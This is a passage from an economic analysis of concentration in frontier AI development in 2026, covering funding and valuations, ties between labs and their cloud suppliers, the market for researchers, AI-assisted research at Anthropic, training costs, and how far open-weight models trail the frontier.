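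*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) has the same difficulty with business relationships. It maps thousands of links between suppliers and customers and bases each organisation's share on its number of links. On the scale used here, AI models score about 360 and computing hardware about 540. The paper still calls the supply chain highly concentrated, because the top tenth of organisations in each group have about 85% of the links. But the hardware group has 740 organisations, so its top tenth is 74 organisations, far more than a few. The paper acknowledges that weighting by revenue would probably give higher scores.

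Akimitsu also groups models by the developer's country, which gives a much higher score. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 as the United States and China pulled ahead of other countries. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would produce that score, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it by about 340 points. The figures for 2025, the last full year, are a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones released 68, which gives a score of a little over 4,000, still more than double the threshold.

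Usage data avoids the problem of counting minor models, since a model that nobody uses adds nothing. Akimitsu takes this data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the traffic and no other reached 16%. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity. The score of 1,149 probably understates concentration across all AI use, because OpenRouter users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and OpenAI's roughly one billion users mostly reach its models through ChatGPT.

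### Private funding, valuations and revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic received 32.5% of the world's venture capital in the first nine months of 2026. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), citing the data company CB Insights, reports that startups raised $698.3 billion in total, including $132 billion for OpenAI and $95 billion for Anthropic. Adding the $20 billion that xAI raised before SpaceX listed its shares brings the combined share to about 35%.

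Data companies report different totals, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share is similar whichever total we use. Crunchbase counts $679 billion over the same nine months, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). That total would make their share 33%. The estimates differ more for single quarters. For the third quarter, Crunchbase counts $159 billion, CB Insights $187.2 billion, and the accounting firm KPMG $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

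A few huge rounds account for most of the labs' share of venture funding. In the first quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo (Alphabet's driverless-car company) together raised $180 billion, about 60% of the world total, according to Crunchbase figures reported by Inc. Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about 42% of venture money in the first half of the year. In the third quarter, OpenAI raised $10 billion, more than any other company, but this was only 5% of the total.

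The labs' share was probably much smaller in 2025. Startups raised roughly $350 billion in the first nine months of that year, about half as much as in the same period of 2026. Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 was a little under 4% of the nine-month total, while its two rounds in 2026 were almost 14%.

Other startups still raise money, but the number of deals fell by 18% from the previous year. The average deal in 2026 was $49.8 million, while the median was $3.4 million. AI companies of all kinds received $495.5 billion, 71% of the total. Within that sum, OpenAI and Anthropic alone contribute almost 1,080 points to the HHI.

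These totals leave out money raised on the stock market. Anthropic's listing brought in $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the seven founders for shares they sold. Including the $26 billion private placement, the company itself received about $105 billion, more than half of what all the world's startups raised in the third quarter.

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in 14 months. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and at $965 billion in May, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing includes shares that employees and others could still receive. Without those shares, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Amazon's 14.6%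 and Google's 13.4% stakes are percentages of this smaller figure. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation comes from unnamed people, and SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation at its June listing included its rocket and satellite businesses.

Revenue would be a better basis for comparing the labs, but few of them publish it. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) quotes a CNBC figure of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The 2025 figure is the most reliable of the recent ones because American rules require a company that sells shares to the public to have its annual accounts audited, while interim figures are not normally audited.

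Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $81 billion on 31 October, which is the largest number in circulation but also the least firm. This "run rate" projects revenue from a short recent period over a whole year, so for a fast-growing company it far exceeds the revenue the company has actually earned. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, nearly twice its revenue for that year.

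Nobody outside the companies can use the labs' revenue to calculate a reliable Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration. Google and Meta do not report their labs' revenue separately. OpenAI has not published accounts, so any figure for its revenue is either its own unaudited statement or a leak. SpaceX's third-quarter AI revenue of $7.6 billion, compared with about $17 billion for Anthropic, is unaudited and may include rent from other labs.

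### Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon and Google have put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic, counting Google's purchase at the listing. Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about $4.50 for every dollar the two companies have invested. Anthropic has promised Microsoft another $44.9 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

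Some of these investments depend on computing. Amazon will lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, releasing $5 billion each time Anthropic reaches a set level of computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nvidia bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, provides $42 billion in loans to cover Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

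Critics call these deals circular because the companies that invest in Anthropic get money back when it buys computing from them. The suppliers' sales then partly reflect their own investments, which makes demand for computing look stronger than it would be without them. But Anthropic also earns money from customers outside these deals. Its annualised revenue is $81 billion, and about $70 billion of its computing commitments fall due within a year, which leaves little for its other costs.

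The investors also profit from Anthropic's rising value before they sell any shares. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, and Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake. If Anthropic got into trouble, both companies could lose part of these gains and one of their largest cloud customers at the same time.

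Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude for a fee, made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The share for the first nine months of 2026 was 44%, so it fell to about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, and may put their own computing needs, or those of rival labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

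OpenAI similarly depends on a few companies for computing power. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and most of those chips come from Nvidia, which is also an OpenAI investor. OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models. It has received none since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

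The HHI treats each lab as independent despite these ties. Counting Google DeepMind and Anthropic as one firm would raise the five labs' score from about 2,220 to about 3,220, but it would overstate their connection, because Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes and the two labs compete for the same customers. Still, Google has a financial interest in Anthropic's success and supplies much of the computing power Anthropic needs, so a score that reflected the real relationship would fall between the two.

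The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies, studied partnerships of this kind while Lina Khan was its chair. Its staff report of January 2025 examined how agreements between cloud providers and AI developers affect access to inputs such as computing power. The investments have since come to overlap more, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now each have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Khan, who has left the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

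### Where concentration is high, moderate and low

Concentration is very high in the machines that print advanced chips, in packaging, in memory and in AI accelerators, where one to three firms hold nearly the whole market. Chip-design software is just above the American threshold for high concentration. Cloud services and the ownership of AI chips are moderately concentrated, and so is AI venture funding in 2026, though a few rounds account for most of that. The labs' use of computing power is moderately to highly concentrated, depending on how much the smaller and Chinese developers use. Concentration is low only when measured by the number of models each developer releases or business links each organisation has, both of which are weak measures of who could build the next leading system.

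## Where the researchers work and what it costs to hire them

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and in 2024 they hired about two-thirds of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. Far fewer people have worked on the largest training runs, and in 2025 Meta offered some of them more than any university and most start-ups could pay. But researchers can leave to found a competitor, and AI agents have begun to do part of their work.

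### Who counts as talent

The broadest data on AI talent come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by the research, datasets and models they have produced. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, uses these data to count 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. India came second with 50,460. The American figure is about 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed, but the data leave out China.

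*Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers a smaller group, the researchers who had papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It misses people whose employers no longer let them publish their best work, a restriction now common at frontier labs.

A lab's headcount overstates the number of researchers, because it includes people who do no research. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times, but many of the new jobs were in sales and customer support.

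The scarcest people are those who have worked on very large training runs and know, for example, what to do when a run on 100,000 chips becomes unstable after three weeks. No public dataset shows how many there are. People can get this experience only at a company that can afford such a run, so this talent is probably about as concentrated as the labs' use of computing power.

The number of new AI PhDs depends on the definition. American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in 2024 in software subjects relevant to AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026). To track jobs, the same chapter uses a survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, which found only 442 new AI PhDs who went to work in industry, academia or government.

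### How companies overtook the universities

Universities once led AI research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) found that 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

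By 2025 universities had almost disappeared from the list of notable models. Stanford HAI reports 87 models from industry, five from joint projects, two from other organisations and one from academia. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch AI's researchers choose the models on the list by hand for technical advances, citations or historical importance, so it measures prominence as much as capability.

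The flow of new PhDs into industry, however, has stopped growing.

| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| All three sectors, including government | 362 | 442 |
| Industry's share | 77% | 65% |

By the chapter's own figures, the number of graduates entering industry stayed flat and industry's share fell, although the summary says the share "stayed flat". Stanford HAI takes this trend as evidence against a brain drain from universities, but the evidence is weak because the survey records only first jobs and counts every graduate equally. A lab could hire the year's 20 most sought-after graduates without visibly changing the totals, and someone who takes a temporary research post at a university can still join a lab later.

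Researchers who stay in universities also lack the means to study frontier models. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that academics without industrial-scale computing can work on small models or efficient methods but often can't reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their largest systems. Free cloud credits help, but they may steer research towards topics that suit the provider. Companies also withhold what outsiders would need to repeat their work. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code.

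A small team can still do well by choosing its data carefully. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks.

### Where the leading researchers come from

American labs depend heavily on people who grew up elsewhere. MacroPolo used researchers' first degrees as a guide to their origins. Of the researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2022, whom it treats as roughly the top fifth of the field, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Among the top 2% of researchers, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

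China had been catching up. In 2019, only 11% of the wider group worked there, compared with 59% in the United States. The American advantage in attracting people has also shrunk since then. Stanford HAI estimates that the net inflow of leading AI authors and inventors to the United States fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a rolling 12-month average. This drop has little immediate effect on a pool of 220,000 people, but foreign students earned 55% of American doctorates in AI software subjects in 2024. If fewer come or stay, the labs will have fewer graduates to hire.

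DeepSeek shows that a strong lab does not have to depend on American training. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Hoover Institution, 2025), Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on the company's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. The study covers only one company, but it means that American labs cannot keep the necessary skills to themselves by outbidding each other for staff in California.

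### What Meta offered in 2025

Meta began hiring for a new superintelligence group in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers. In its largest deal, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the group.

The offers to individual researchers are much less certain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman, whose company competes with Meta, did not name anyone who had received such an offer. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size and that the money was not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, denied that the three had received $100 million to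 sign.

Reports of two larger offers from Meta rely on unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, refused a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October, on terms that neither side published. Such figures usually include shares that the employee receives over several years, often subject to conditions, so they are not comparable with a salary.

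At least two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its older AI teams. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would not match Meta's offers to individual employees because that would be unfair to colleagues at the same level. OpenAI raised its pay, and by the end of 2025 its stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to the Wall Street Journal.

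Universities and most start-ups cannot afford such pay, but it is small compared with what a frontier lab spends on computing. A team of 50 researchers who each cost $10 million a year would cost $500 million a year. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends at least $12 billion a year on computing for research, training and its own use. If the team's decisions made that computing 5% more productive, the gain would be worth $600 million, more than the team's pay. At a lab with a tenth of the computing, the same 5% improvement would be worth $60 million. The labs with the most computing power can therefore justify the highest offers for the same person.

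### Staff who leave to start a rival

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, is the most successful lab started by departing staff. In 2024 OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in spring 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in its first funding round. Later in 2025, former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched Periodic Labs, which applies AI to materials science, and Yann LeCun left Meta to start his own company.

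California law makes it easier for researchers to join or found a competitor, because the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872. Departing staff may not take documents or trade secrets, but they can use their general skill and experience at a rival immediately. British law gives employees less freedom, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year.

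Large labs can also hire the founders back. Safe Superintelligence lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. Thinking Machines lost Tulloch to Meta and then two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Of these new companies, only Anthropic is among the five labs whose computing power Epoch AI has estimated.

Much of the movement is between the leading labs. The *State of Talent Report* (2025), by the venture capital firm SignalFire, used career profiles to estimate the share of employees who remained two years after joining: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. These figures predate Meta's hiring campaign. They suggest that pay is not the only thing that affects whether employees stay, since Meta paid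 well and still kept the smallest share of the four.

Scientists at Los Alamos had almost none of this bargaining power. The government housed them on an isolated mesa, censored their mail and restricted their travel. It paid those from universities roughly what they had earned there, and no other American employer could bid for people to design a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 and returned to the University of Liverpool. He could not have founded a competing laboratory, because the state controlled the uranium and plutonium as well as the knowledge. Frontier labs also want to keep their methods secret, but their researchers live in the same few cities and can change employers in a week.

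### Whether AI agents make researchers less decisive

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human. "Leads" means level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 and none had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

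According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic derived the measure from Slack messages and other work records. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July Anthropic sampled 20% of the work each week, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may have misjudged how much a person contributed to a task, since conversations away from the keyboard leave no record. The measure is also a poor guide to importance, because one decision about a model's design can matter more than hundreds of routine experiments.

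A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, shows why automating a quarter of the work need not make a lab much faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If agents did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the lab would work 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If they did 90% instantly, it would work ten times as fast. These calculations assume that the share of tasks equals the share of time, and they leave out the help AI gives with the other tasks. In practice, people still limit the pace. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

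METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share. Simply splitting the extra 0.9 in that proportion suggests that Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

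METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

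Employees' own estimates are far higher. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, with good reason. In a 2025 experiment, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random when they could use AI. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's speed, but it does show that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

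The evidence so far suggests that AI helps researchers get more done but doesn't let a lab do without them. METR found that people at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But judgement about what to try next may not stay scarce. In Anthropic's tests, its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news.

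If agents replaced researchers, the number of workers a lab had would depend on how many chips it could run. Suppose two labs have equally good staff, but one has ten times the computing power. If research output is proportional to the square root of the product of staff and computing power, the larger lab produces √10, or about 3.2, times as much. If agents did all the work and output rose in proportion to computing power, it would produce ten times as much. Diminishing returns would narrow the gap, but the lab with more chips would still have the advantage.

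Automation could also help newcomers, since a company with money but no famous researchers could rent computing power and agents. But those agents would be older than the ones its rivals use, because Anthropic has not released the models behind its recent acceleration. Departing staff would be much less able to start competitors, because they could take their experience but not the agents or the chips.

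## Why frontier development concentrates, and what works against it

Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a lab with more customers pays less per customer. Scarce chips, data from users and reinvested revenue add to the large labs' advantage. But rivals keep catching up. Few models have led in measured capability for more than a couple of months since early 2024, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

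### Fixed costs and how fast they have risen

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, the main training run on general data, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a smaller fixed cost for each use. Running the finished model costs little per request. In September 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 GPT-4o tokens, which was probably close to what they cost to produce.

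In a hypothetical example, two labs each spend $1 billion a year on training and $10 a year to serve each user. The annual cost per user is $110 for a lab with 10 million users and $15 for one with 200 million. If both charged $20 a year, the larger lab would make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $90 on every customer. The same model can also edit text, write code and plan holidays, so a lab that moves into a new line of business doesn't have to pay for pre-training again.

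The fixed cost has risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used for leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew only about threefold a year because chips became cheaper. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Released | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
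| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60–100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $500 million |

Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates like these usually cover only the final training run and leave out the trial runs that a lab needs to find a workable design.

When fixed costs rise and the market stays the same size, fewer labs can survive. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Korinek and Vipra think rising fixed costs helped end the independence of three smaller AI companies in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. But the market for AI was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

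### An illustration of how many firms can survive

A simple model of entry, with invented numbers, shows why the comparison between cost and demand matters. Suppose that demand is linear, so that customers buy S × (100 − P) units at a price of P, where S is the size of the market. Serving them costs nothing extra. There are n identical firms, and each chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Before paying its fixed cost, each firm then earns

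S × (100 ÷ (n + 1))²

Firms keep entering until one more would push these earnings below the fixed cost, F.

| Number of firms | Price | Earnings per firm, S = 1 | Earnings per firm, S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 33 | 1,111 | 4,444 |
| 3 | 25 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 20 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 17 | 278 | 1,111 |

Rising fixed costs concentrate a market only when they grow faster than demand. With market size S = 1 and fixed cost F = 400, four firms survive, because a fifth would reduce each firm's earnings to 278, which is less than F. If F rises to 1,600 while S stays at 1, only one firm survives, and the price rises from 20 to 50. If S also quadruples, four firms survive and the price stays at 20.

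The illustration probably overstates small firms' prospects, because it assumes that rivals hold back output to keep prices up. If labs sold nearly identical models and undercut one another until prices barely covered the cost of serving them, none would recover its training costs, and eventually only one could stay in business. Korinek and Vipra thought that the market was close to such a price war in September 2024. On a site where users compared anonymous answers, OpenAI's best model had only about a 52% chance of beating Google's, and many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Digital platforms went through a similar period of rapid entry and heavy losses in the early 2000s before a few companies came to dominate, so fierce competition now does not rule out high concentration later.

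### Training costs and revenue since 2024

In April 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a frontier training run cost about $100 million, that runs then in preparation would cost about $1 billion, and that the figure could reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Labs don't publish the cost of individual runs, so outsiders can't check the forecast. Estimates of training compute suggest uneven growth since GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about three times as many as GPT-4, and that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as many as GPT-4. It labels both figures speculative.

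According to Grogan, GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better results from more post-training on a smaller model. He concludes that frontier capability no longer requires enormous spending on pre-training. But a lab still has to pay for post-training and experiments before it can sell anything, so its total research spending measures the fixed cost better than the cost of its largest training run does.

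According to its accounts, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, almost five times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue in those six months was $16.29 billion, compared with $4.58 billion in all of 2025. Less than half of the 2025 revenue probably came in the first half of that year, since the company was growing fast. If so, revenue grew more than sevenfold, faster than spending on computing. This doesn't show that the market has room for more labs, since Anthropic may have won some of its customers from rivals, and most other labs don't publish comparable accounts.

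Anthropic's costs are also about to rise sharply. If two-thirds of the $103 billion a year due under its five largest computing contracts went to research, training and internal use, spending on them would be nearly six times its level in the first half of 2026. To keep the same ratio of revenue to research spending, Anthropic would need revenue of about $190 billion a year, more than twice its annualised revenue at the end of October.

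### Chips and power reserved years ahead

Long contracts make it harder for a newcomer to start. Marciniak argues that high fixed costs favour companies that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon, for example, run until 2033 and 2036. Even a well-funded new lab may find that others have already booked the chips and electricity it needs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that large cloud companies have quadrupled their capital expenditure since GPT-4's release, but that demand for tokens still appears to be growing much faster than supply.

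Scarcity of chips also protects the labs that already have them from the price war described above. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models the price of AI services as the sum of the basic cost of serving a request, a premium that climbs steeply as a lab nears its capacity limit, and a markup that grows with the lab's market share. A lab running at full capacity gains nothing from cutting its price, because it can't serve the customers it would attract. A chip shortage may therefore keep new labs out while keeping several existing ones in business.

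Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated chatbots. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter. But few people could have done the same even then, and the cost has risen since.

### Data from users

People who use a chatbot or coding assistant produce data that can improve the next model: they correct its mistakes, rate its answers and accept or reject its code. A better model attracts more users, who produce more data, which may make the model better still. Zhang and Zhang work out when this loop would turn a small lead into a monopoly. In plain words, a lead grows by itself when the extra customers it attracts bring in enough useful data to improve the next model faster than other forces shrink the lead. Their condition has this form:

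flow of new data relative to decay × response of customers to quality × productivity of data > pull back towards equality

The condition depends on strong assumptions. The main version starts with four equal firms. Customers choose among them by quality, price and random differences in taste (logit demand), so even a worse model keeps some users. Data and compute have increasing returns, so doubling both more than doubles the value of the result. Old data loses usefulness at a constant rate.

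In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, the market tips towards a single winner when a firm turns use into training data more than about 1.5 times as fast as data decays. They deliberately set their baseline ratio below this threshold, at 1.2, so their model doesn't show which side of it the real market is on. Their formula and simulation also give different results for the baseline market, which should tip towards monopoly according to the formula but stays balanced in the simulation. When a firm's stock of data is steady, new data exactly replaces what decays, so the formula's first term equals 1. The baseline values then give about 1.6 on the left side of the formula and 0.6 on the right.

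Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data is the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that data feedback can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch of data is worth much less than the last. They also note that ChatGPT users, unlike members of a social network, gain little directly when other people join. Habit probably matters more, because it keeps people with a familiar product after a slightly better one appears.

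Newcomers have a harder time collecting data than the early labs, which gathered much of the web before restrictions on crawlers spread. A study cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Labs can partly replace the missing text with synthetic data generated by their own models, but this requires more computing power, which the largest labs have.

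### Revenue that pays for the next model

Better models bring in customers, whose payments finance the computing for the next model. Marciniak calls this a cumulative advantage. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, for example, covered nearly all its operating costs, including research. A lab with little revenue has to persuade investors to pay for each new model.

So far investors have often been willing to fund frontier labs, and Meta can draw on its advertising income instead. While such money is available, a lab can keep developing frontier models without winning many customers. If AI shares fell further and investors withdrew, the labs with the most revenue would be much more financially secure than the rest.

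### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%.

Followers benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of GPT-4's standard falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in a year and about $6 million in two. The leading labs use the same improvements to build better models, so followers get cheap access only to earlier frontier models.

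DeepSeek is the best-known example. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A month later it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step before answering. Grogan attributes the V3 figure to R1 and compares it with Amodei's forecast of $5–10 billion. He concludes that DeepSeek matched the frontier at about a thousandth of the expected cost and refuted the idea that high training costs protect the leading labs.

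That comparison doesn't work, because DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also excludes researchers' pay and the further training that turned V3 into R1. It counts the cost of renting chips for two months, which is much cheaper than buying a cluster. Amodei was forecasting the cost of future models, not of matching existing ones.

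GPT-4 is a fairer comparison. OpenAI released it 21 months before V3, and training it cost an estimated $60–100 million. If the cost of matching GPT-4 fell fourfold a year, it would have been $5–9 million by December 2024. DeepSeek's figure was therefore close to the existing trend, though V3 was also the better model. V3 scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, while the original GPT-4 scored 126.

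DeepSeek saved compute by designing V3 as a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. It trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This matches Epoch AI's estimate and is about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. In May 2025, a revised R1 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the training compute.

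Efficient methods have made it cheaper to follow the leaders, but it is still expensive, and DeepSeek has had to grow. It used about three times as much compute for V4-Pro, released in April 2026, as for V3, and by October it was close to raising $12 billion.

A follower can also save money by training on a rival's outputs, a method called distillation. The follower sends the rival's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this, but it didn't publish the evidence. Distillation can help a follower catch up, but it is unlikely to put the follower ahead, because it needs a better model to copy. A leading lab can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or by not releasing its best model.

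### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight releases let other companies use a capable model without paying to train it. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta had two reasons to give its Llama models away. It earns its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business, and its first Llama model was too weak to compete with the leaders as a paid product.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The delay was six months under a stricter test, in which the open-weight model had to score higher than the earlier leader. The average gap in scores was 8 points on Epoch's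 index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

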